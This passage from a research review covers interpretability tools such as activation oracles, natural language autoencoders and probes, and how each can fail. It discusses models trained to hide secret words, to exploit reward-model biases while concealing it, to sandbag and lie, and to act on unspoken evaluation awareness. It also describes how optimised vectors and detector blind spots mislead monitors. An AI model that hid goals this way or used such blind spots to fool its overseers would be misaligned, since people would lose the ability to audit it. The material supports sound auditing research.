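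In the arithmetic test, Qwen had to answer a long calculation without writing out any steps. When asked which number Qwen was about to produce, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was −8,369 or 138. The researchers did not check whether the correct answer ranked high among the oracle's other candidates. The second half of the model may also have done much of the calculation, in which case the activations the oracle read did not yet contain the answer.

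The sycophancy test used questions on which Qwen switches its answer from A to B when the user hints at a preference, although its written reasoning never mentions the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle separated influenced from uninfluenced responses with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training examples. The dataset had ten prompts with the hint and ten without. If each prompt contributed one response, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13, so 0.60 could reflect either guessing or some real ability.

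The best-controlled test concerned missing information. The researchers gave Qwen puzzles that either contained every necessary fact (a pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide) or lacked one (a pool with a floor area of 250 square metres). They selected 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information.

| Puzzle | Words at the tested position | Oracle reports missing information |
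|---|---|---|
| Complete | the model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | the model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete case | 57% |

Every report in the first row was made up, because nothing was missing. The first and last rows used the same words but different puzzles, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, so the verdict seems to depend on the words and not on the puzzle. According to the detailed results, the oracle never named the missing fact, though the post's summary gives one success. This result would be stronger if a probe could find the missing fact in the activations for "That means we only need to". If no probe could, the information may not have been there, in which case the oracle could not have reported it.

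Other answers were too vague to test. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to 77 queries to be generic. One example was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. The more specific answers were often invented. When Qwen was counting the ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

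The oracle did a little better at explaining why Qwen was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason at about 10% of 2,300 such points, or about 5% after the researchers removed cases where a language model could find the reason from the preceding text alone. They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 transcripts to give a different reason, without changing the tokens whose activations the oracle received. The oracle's answer matched the new reason in eight transcripts, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one, the edit replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 with a check of the last digit, and the oracle reported uncertainty "beyond the last digit".

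The oracle did not receive the activations for those keywords, so it must have recovered the keywords from the activations that followed. Text inversion therefore does read information from the activations, but it recovers what the text contained, which may differ from what the model will act on.

An oracle is also a language model with its own knowledge, so it can answer without using the activation. This made it hard to interpret tests on topics that Qwen avoids because of Chinese censorship. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle. The oracle stated the censored facts more readily without activations than with them.

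Neither explanation covers every success. Bersia and Gaintseva made models with different secret words give identical neutral replies, such as "Okay, got it." An oracle trained on the original model still recovered the words well, at least from models trained to give helpful hints. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same with natural language autoencoders. They used three copies of each of four models, with each copy hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. A copy's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference could only have come from the activations.

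Text inversion can produce both false readings and missed effects. Suppose a story says, "She closed the bird book and started on her tax return." An oracle that recovers nearby words may give a false reading of birds when the model goes on to write about tax. It misses an effect when the nearby words don't mention the concept that drives the behaviour. The user's preference in the sycophancy test may be an example, because it changed Qwen's answer without appearing in the reasoning.

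### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

The blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found come from the oracle's training. In the clearest condition, the oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, even though that copy was the closest match to the model under test.

The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". For each word, the researchers fine-tuned some copies to give hints and others to refuse requests for the secret. They trained some copies only on conversations about the secret and mixed ordinary conversations into the training of the rest. The figures above are for hint-giving copies trained without ordinary conversations. All the oracles had the same training questions and answers, so they differed only in which model supplied the activations.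 Every oracle did worse on the copies that refused, and the gaps between oracles were smaller.

The training details describe each oracle as an adapter on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the oracles probably did not inherit the tendency to withhold the secret word. More likely, though the study did not test this, fine-tuning leaves a trace of the word in almost all of a copy's activations, including those for unrelated text, and the oracles learn to ignore it during training. None of their training questions has the secret word as its answer, so an oracle that responded to the trace would often be wrong.

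A copy that hid both "leaf" and "moon" shows that the blind spot is specific to a word. On prompts asking for a hint, the oracles gave the two words these average probabilities:

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Copy hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Copy hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the first row, each oracle's own word lost more than half its probability, while the other word lost at most a quarter. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the last two rows as reverse patterns, but that is not quite right, because the "moon" oracle still gives "moon" a higher probability than "leaf". All three oracles detect "moon" more easily, so the fair comparison is with the oracle trained on the original model.

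One test of whether the word was still present inside the failing oracles used probes trained on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words a copy was hiding. Near the last layer, on hint prompts, the probe was right 93.0% of the time for the "leaf" oracle and 94.3% for the oracle trained on the original model, compared with 20% for guessing. In token scores computed from the same activations, however, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle and 3 in the other.

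The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers averaged each oracle's activations over the tokens of its answer. If the "leaf" oracle consistently answered "tree", a probe could learn to map "tree" to "leaf" even if the oracle didn't represent "leaf" at all. The training and test examples also came from the same ten copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise the copies instead of their words. The researchers raise this second problem for their probes on the copies' own activations.

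Removing parts of the adapter provides better evidence. The researchers switched it off in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the oracle's own word on 20 hint prompts. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0, depending on the word. For "flag", it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73. Switching it off in the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, while switching it off in the last six made little difference. Removing part of the adapter cannot supply the secret word, so the information must have been reaching the oracle all along. However, the researchers tested each oracle only on its own word, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement is specific to the blind spot.

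Such errors are mostly missed effects, and checking for low confidence would not have caught them. In one comparison on the "leaf" copy, the "leaf" oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the oracle trained on the original model. But it gave "leaf" less than half the probability that the other oracle did.

### Descriptions trained to rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder does not need questions or labelled answers. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

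‖h − R(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbaliser and reconstructor in two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised text snippets, following instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser wrote descriptions of new activations, and training made descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learned by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. A KL penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its style at the end of the first stage.

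The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The method rescales every activation to length 1, so the descriptions, like an oracle's answers, cannot reflect the length of a vector shown alone.

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that people nevertheless treat good reconstruction as a test of whether a description is faithful.

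### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this test cannot establish whether a description's claims are true. A description might claim both that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents a decision by the model to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor. The second is about what the activation does. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector, so a false claim that doesn't move the vector scores as well as a true one.

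They contrast reconstruction with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This experiment could have shown that the feature played no part in the answer, whereas reconstruction does not test what a description predicts about the model's behaviour.

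The two-number bird example shows how the score can favour a wrong description. The later layers produce text about birds when h₂ exceeds 2.5 and do not use h₁. Suppose the reconstructor turns "about birds" into (4, 3), the average bird activation, and "about something else" into (1, 1). The verbaliser gets a higher reward for the description whose reconstruction has the smaller squared error.

| Activation | What the model writes about | Error of "about birds" | Error of "about something else" |
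|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), a real bird passage | birds | 1 | 20 |
| (4, 1), the cooking passage plus (3, 0) | something else | 4 | 9 |
| (1, 3), the cooking passage plus (0, 2) | birds | 9 | 4 |

The reward is higher for the right description of the real passage but for the wrong description of both edited ones, so the second row is a false reading and the third is a missed effect. This happens because the error counts both numbers equally, although the model uses only h₂. Rescaling the vectors to the same length does not change which description gets the higher reward. Even a very low error does not guarantee that a description is right. For the activation (4, 2.5), "about birds" has an error of only 0.25, lower than for the real bird passage, but the model still does not write about birds.

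Claims about causes are even harder to check by reconstruction. Suppose one description of the real passage ends "because h₁ is high" and another ends "because h₂ is high", and the reconstructor returns (4, 3) for both. The two descriptions get the same score, although only the second is true. To find out which is true, someone has to change h₁ and h₂ separately and see what the model writes.

This argument shows that a good score does not guarantee a true description, but not that high-scoring descriptions are usually false. Training would still favour true claims on average if false ones generally led the reconstructor to a worse vector, but the evidence that they do is weak. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting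 unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, and all the claims were about the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the score measured closeness instead of truth.

More training did not make the descriptions more truthful. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that this rate rose with ordinary reconstruction training, and they proposed a different training signal to limit the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures of usefulness improved early in training, but some of the auditing measures could get worse later.

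*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's independent version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

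### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that used the descriptions to change what a model did. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Steering with the difference between the vectors made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The vector may simply have promoted the word "mouse", since the edited description contained it.

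A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus usually gave one even though the user asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to answer with an odd number, so the description had captured something that affected the model's choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

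Šekrst and Geld accept these results but attribute them to the steering rather than the reconstruction score. They also point out that the vector may have acted like an instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case, the results would not show that the model had held a belief about rewards. Whether the vector acted as an instruction or reflected a belief matters less for detecting false readings, because the model's behaviour did move towards the reported concept.

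Descriptions also follow the direction of a vector quite closely. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman, and had a verbaliser describe the result. Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word (here "queen"), and almost none named the subtracted word. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, which suggests that the verbaliser was not just free-associating from those words. For most of the fine-tuned models that hid a secret word, descriptions of the difference between the model and its original also revealed the word. The method was less successful at detecting models whose narrow fine-tuning had made them misbehave more broadly. On that task it beat a test that used only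 the models' outputs, but not the best specialised methods.

In the most practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had been trained to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents could identify the cause without access to the training data when they used a natural language autoencoder, but not reliably when they used sparse autoencoders. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained near the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not what connected them. A concept may therefore be missing from the descriptions only because the autoencoder was trained on the wrong layer.

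These studies show that descriptions are often informative about activations from real text and simple combinations of them. The objection remains unanswered for activations that someone has optimised, because a description of those may score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld also note that the auditing test had a planted answer. Auditors most want to use descriptions on real models suspected of hiding a goal, but descriptions are hardest to verify there because there is no planted answer to check them against.

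### What a gradient search could distinguish

No published study appears to have used gradient search to separate these causes. If a search finds a false reading or a missed effect, it shows that the detector's output can fail to match the model's behaviour, but not why. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one factor and keep the rest fixed.

A vector found from random noise has no surrounding text, so text inversion in the strict sense cannot explain why the oracle answered "Bird" for the constrained vector. But the oracle could still have responded as it would to a vector taken from near the word "bird". A search could look for a vector that makes the oracle answer "yes" when asked whether the text mentions birds and "no" when asked whether the model is about to write about them. Finding one would prove little on its own, since an optimiser can probably make the two answers differ.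 But if the model wrote about birds whenever the second answer was "yes" and not when it was "no", regardless of the first answer, that would be evidence that the oracle distinguishes what the text mentions from what the model is about to write.

The oracle's training is the easiest cause to isolate, because several oracles can read the same vector. Suppose two searches for a missed effect start from the same steering vector for "leaf", one against the oracle trained on the original model and the other against the "leaf" oracle. Both searches use the same behaviour loss, so if the "leaf" oracle stops reporting the word after a much smaller change, the difference must come from the oracles. Showing both oracles the starting vector might reveal the blind spot without a search, but the search would also measure its size.

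Gradients cannot pass through the words of a description sampled from a natural language autoencoder. A search can instead raise the probability of one fixed description, as the oracle search did with "Bird". The reconstructor R allows a more direct test. For any description z, the activation with zero error is R(z), so a researcher can start there and search for the nearest activation at which the model no longer behaves as z describes. In the bird example, this search moves from (4, 3) to (4, 2.5), a distance of 0.5.

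The distance needs to be large compared with the autoencoder's ordinary errors. A fraction of variance explained between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% unexplained, so a typical reconstruction misses its activation by 45% to 63% of the typical distance between an activation and the average. If a smaller change can alter the behaviour, one cannot tell from a typical score whether the description is right about that behaviour.

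## How to test a detector and how to improve it

### Matching evidence to claims

A high accuracy score, a successful steering test and a vector that misleads the detector support different claims. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about a model's internals into three levels, using refusal of harmful requests as their example.

Association is the lowest level. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the answer. The next level is intervention. If adding a vector changes how often the model refuses, the vector gives some control over refusal on the tested prompts. It may not work on other prompts, and the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. The highest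 level is counterfactual and involves finding which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the internal variables affect one another.

Even together, successful detection and steering with a vector do not prove that the model represents the concept by that vector's direction. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or it may act through a shortcut that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. To support that claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector works on different kinds of text, affects little besides the concept, and combines with the model's other computations as the concept should. The experiment that swapped squares in the arithmetic model came close to this standard, because nearly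 every swap produced the answer that the rest of the calculation required.

Papers often don't distinguish these levels. In a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged verbs such as "encodes" by their usual meaning, so the audit measures loose wording rather than false findings.

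A confirmed false reading is evidence from an intervention. It disproves the claim that the concept of birds affects the model's behavior whenever the detector registers it, at least for activations that someone has set. A search that finds no false readings supports the claim only as far as the search was thorough.

### Checks on a search result

If a search finds a vector that makes a detector report birds but does not seem to steer the model towards them, a researcher has to rule out several more ordinary explanations before calling the reading false. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used many of the necessary checks on a different problem in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took the prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then used the sign as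 a label for each prompt to score detectors that read only earlier activations. Telling the model that nobody was evaluating it cut the rate of section signs to below 1% on every dataset, so the label depended on the concept. None of the detectors predicted the sign reliably.

Random vectors of the same length show how the detector and the model react to any disturbance of that size. If an oracle answers "Bird" to a third of them, the same answer to an optimised vector means little. The comparison vectors should also go through the same selection as the real ones. Donnelly and colleagues' best probe out of ten did not clearly do better than luck. Its median AUROC over four datasets was 0.661, while the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions put through the same choice of layer was 0.692. This baseline is rather strict, because they took the percentile within each dataset and then the median,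 and a direction that is lucky on one dataset need not be lucky on the others. Repeating the search with several seeds guards against relying on a single run that happens to succeed.

Testing on new prompts reveals effects that the search prompts could not. Braun found that steering effects vary across samples, so testing many prompts is more informative than collecting many answers to a few. Asking new questions shows whether a reading depends on one wording.

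Testing a range of steering strengths reveals effects that appear only above a threshold, but a strong vector can also suppress a behaviour by damaging the model. Donnelly and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at each strength. Steering away from evaluation awareness, with a vector 12% as long as a typical activation at each of six layers, cut the section-sign rate from 98.1% to 46.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. At 14%, the rate fell to 29.6%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so damage to the model may explain some of the further drop in the rate.

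Blind judging removes the influence of the experimenter's expectations. Donnelly and colleagues used a language model judge to find reasoning that openly mentioned being tested. They gave the judge the reasoning but not the prompt, the dataset or the name of the model. It agreed with a human reader on 47 of 50 examples.

A second detector, trained independently, shows whether a reading is a quirk of the first. Canby and colleagues' completeness and selectivity scores rely on this principle. The training must be fully separate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* studied natural language autoencoders on synthetic texts whose facts were all known, and found that a verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. With a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output, the share of coded claims that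 affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A detector's own stated confidence cannot replace this check, since Torrielli and colleagues found that a confidence figure written by an oracle gave no useful signal.

A question that offers two answers should be asked with the options in both orders. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then repeated the question with the options reversed. If the oracle favoured the first option by a constant amount, every score would shift equally, which would leave the AUROC unchanged but could reverse a verdict. A gradient search could also exploit this preference by finding a vector that pushes the oracle towards whichever option comes first. The study compared 18 ways of reading the oracle's answer, combining three layers, two wordings, and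 three treatments of order (either order alone or the average of both). The best used a single order and reached a median AUROC of 0.632. The best of the same 18 reached 0.580 on the plain model, with the oracle's adapter switched off, so the oracle's training added little.

Checks for surface tokens catch detectors that respond to words instead of the concept. In one dataset, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of these prompts, the oracle's AUROC was 0.967 without a system prompt and 0.103 with one that gave the model a name. The oracle separated the prompts well both times, but in opposite directions, so the high score can't have come from recognising tests.

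Better test items can remove such cues. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses hard negatives, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON when JSON is the concept. The study's own method, an AI agent with tools, beat an activation oracle and sparse autoencoder features by the widest margin on these items. To test written descriptions, Lek and colleagues pair source texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and give no credit to a description that mentions only the loan of a book. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected a vector for one concept while the context suggested another, and their trained model named the injected concept 70% of the time.

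A detector's results on one model may not carry over to another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an activation oracle to detect lies told by eight models trained to have hidden goals. With the threshold set to give 2% false alarms on each model, the oracle caught 6% of the lies of a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics and between 13% and 99% of the lies of the other seven.

Some test settings make a detector look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities was 0.83. They suggest that this bias explains earlier reports of near-chance results. The bias cannot explain the AUROC of 0.60 in the sycophancy test described earlier, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Giving an oracle too few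 activations can also lower its score. When asked why a model was about to reconsider a step, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers. A researcher looks for false readings of "birds" in an activation oracle, using 20 random seeds and vectors of a fixed length. On 600 new prompts, 12% of the unsteered model's answers mention birds. A known bird vector of the same length raises this to 78%, so vectors of this length can steer the model and the prompts can show an effect. Four of 200 random vectors make the oracle answer "Bird".

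| Check | Invented result | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Search with 20 seeds | 14 vectors give "Bird" a probability above 99% with a low behaviour loss | 14 |
| New questions, in both orders | 3 vectors make the oracle choose whichever option comes first | 11 |
| 600 new prompts, blind judge | 4 vectors raise bird mentions to between 20% and 35% | 7 |
| Double strength, text still fluent | 2 vectors raise bird mentions to about 40% | 5 |
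| Second oracle, trained separately | It reports birds for 1 of the 5 vectors | 5 |

Based on the search alone, the success rate would have been 70%, but only 25% of the seeds gave a false reading that survived. Four of the five vectors exploit something particular to the first oracle. The fifth misleads both oracles, which is more worrying because replacing the oracle would not help.

A researcher needs enough prompts to claim that an effect is absent. Suppose one surviving vector produces bird mentions in 13% of answers, compared with 12% for the unsteered model. With 600 answers on each side, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 4.7 points. If the researcher decided beforehand that increases below 5 points don't matter, this counts as no effect. With 30 answers on each side, the interval would run from about −16 to 18 points, so the vector might be steering quite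 strongly.

As a last check, the researcher collects 100 ordinary passages that name a bird and then change the subject. At the end of these passages, the oracle outputs "Bird" 55 times, but the model goes on to write about birds only six times. The oracle therefore gives false readings even without an optimiser, and the optimised vectors may simply resemble activations near the word "bird". If so, training the oracle on better questions about text would be a more promising repair than training it on unusual vectors.

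### Better training questions for oracles

Bauer and colleagues tried to repair oracles in this way and built a benchmark, AObench, to measure the result. Its 11 tests include predicting a number or an answer before the model writes it, naming a secret word, and noticing that a puzzle lacks a necessary fact. One test gives the oracle activations for identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that reads only the tokens should give the same answer each time. The researchers adjusted the scores so that guessing gives zero.

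The largest gain came from changing the training questions, which raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. The old questions asked about details of a long prompt. The activations often did not contain these details, so the questions probably taught the oracle to guess. To write the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from that part's activations. The new questions are also more relevant to false readings, because the right answer depends on what the model goes on to write.

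Training on the model's own text instead of web pages raised the original score to 0.274. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 added about 0.025, and reading five neighbouring layers added about 0.05. All the changes together, including the stronger injection described earlier, brought the score to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

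Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and see the main benefit as an oracle that is easier to use. Their oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In a single run, they also trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would add little to reading the text when monitoring a model, but it could still help establish what a particular activation contains.

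### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues changed the reward for natural language autoencoders. Ordinary training asks the reconstructor for one vector, so its best answer is the average of all the activations that a description fits, rescaled to length 1. For activations of length 1, the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of these, but right and left average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description. Training gives no credit for this true and useful statement.

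The Flow-NLA method adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. The reconstructor must estimate the noise, and the verbaliser's reward depends on the accuracy of this estimate across many noise levels. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), but the noisy version lies midway between right and up, which is (0, 1). Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. A description containing the word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves close to (1, 0) and the error almost disappears.

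Lek and colleagues trained both versions on three models. A language model judge used the descriptions to classify the source text and to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Another judge checked each claim against the source text.

| Model | Training | Text classification | Predicting the response (F1) | Claims the text does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
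| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for classification and made fewer unsupported claims, though even the best system's claims were unsupported 61% of the time. Predictions of the model's response, the measure closest to behaviour, improved for one model and got worse for two. The support check compares claims only with the source text, so if a model were hiding the word "moon", a description that correctly reported it would count as unsupported.

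Like the old reward, the new one does not use the model's later layers, so it gives no extra weight to the parts of an activation that affect behaviour. The new reward may therefore make descriptions of activations more accurate without preventing false readings.

### Training the model to be readable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the model whose activations people want to read. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one layer during training and minimises

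L_LM + w·L_head,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, L_head is the classifiers' error on facts chosen in advance, and w sets its weight. The gradient of L_head passes into the model, which learns to keep those facts linearly readable.

The main test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared recently. With 64 words, new probes trained afterwards reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. In the best configuration, the text-prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Of the words that a newly trained verbaliser named, 44% were correct, up from 6%, so it conveyed much less than the probes could detect.

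The probes could then check the verbaliser's claims. They ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. In a harder test, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with the false one that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probes still reached 0.952 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.508, close to chance, on the model without RECAP. The adversary could change only the description, so the test provides no evidence that the probes are robust to vectors optimised in activation space.

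A more basic limitation of RECAP for false readings is that it guarantees that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it. When the author replaced the activations at the classifiers' layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. Training could even create an extra copy of a concept for the probes while later layers rely on another, as seems to have happened naturally in the question-answering BERT model. The readable copy also has to be maintained, since it began to disappear within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers.

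### Training on the vectors that a search finds

A more direct repair would be to add the vectors from a successful search to the detector's training data, label them by what the model does, retrain the detector and repeat the search. These vectors provide examples, rare in ordinary text, where the usual signs of a concept don't match its effect on behaviour.

The two-number example, where the probe relied on h₁, shows how this could work. Suppose the researcher adds two activations to those from the four original passages: the false reading (4, 1), labelled "not birds", and the missed effect (1, 3), labelled "birds". h₁ no longer separates the two groups. The straight boundary with the widest margin is h₂ = 2.5, which is the rule that the later layers follow.

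The detector could also learn to recognise vectors produced by the search. Suppose activations have a third number, h₃, which is 0 on ordinary text but 5 in every false reading that the search returns. A probe with the score 2h₁ − h₃ − 5 classifies all four original passages correctly and gives the false reading (4, 1, 5) a score of −2, so it seems better. But it still relies on h₁, so the vector (4, 1, 0) gets a score of 3 and is still a false reading. Also training on optimised vectors that do steer towards birds would help, because h₃ would then be high in examples of both classes.

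Detectors and verbalisers do learn such shortcuts. When RECAP's classifiers had to track 512 rare words, they first reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". Only a new probe revealed that the model had not made the words readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes rewarding a verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. Bauer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward specific answers that changed with the context. This improved some AObench scores and lowered others.

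The right answer is also less obvious for an oracle than for a probe. If a vector has no effect on behaviour, the correct output is presumably that no concept was found, but the oracle was not originally trained to express uncertainty. Too many examples labelled "not birds" could also create a blind spot for real birds, like the ones Bersia and Gaintseva found for secret words.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether this kind of training makes activation oracles harder to mislead. *Dreaming Vectors* lists it as future work. The closest evidence comes from the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering. After training that included random noise, one of them rejected 94% of new noise vectors of matching length, so a detector can learn to ignore a type of meaningless vector that it has seen. But the models failed on vectors made by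 unfamiliar methods, which suggests that protection against one search might not extend to another.

A fair experiment would train three oracles on the same ordinary data. The first would get no extra examples, the second would also get the vectors found by the search, and the third would get random vectors of the same length with the same answers. The researcher would then attack all three using the original search with new seeds, and a second search with a different starting point and behaviour loss. If the oracle trained on found vectors resisted only the original search, it would have learned that search's artefacts. If it also resisted the second search and still recognised birds in ordinary text, the training would have brought its readings closer to what the model uses.
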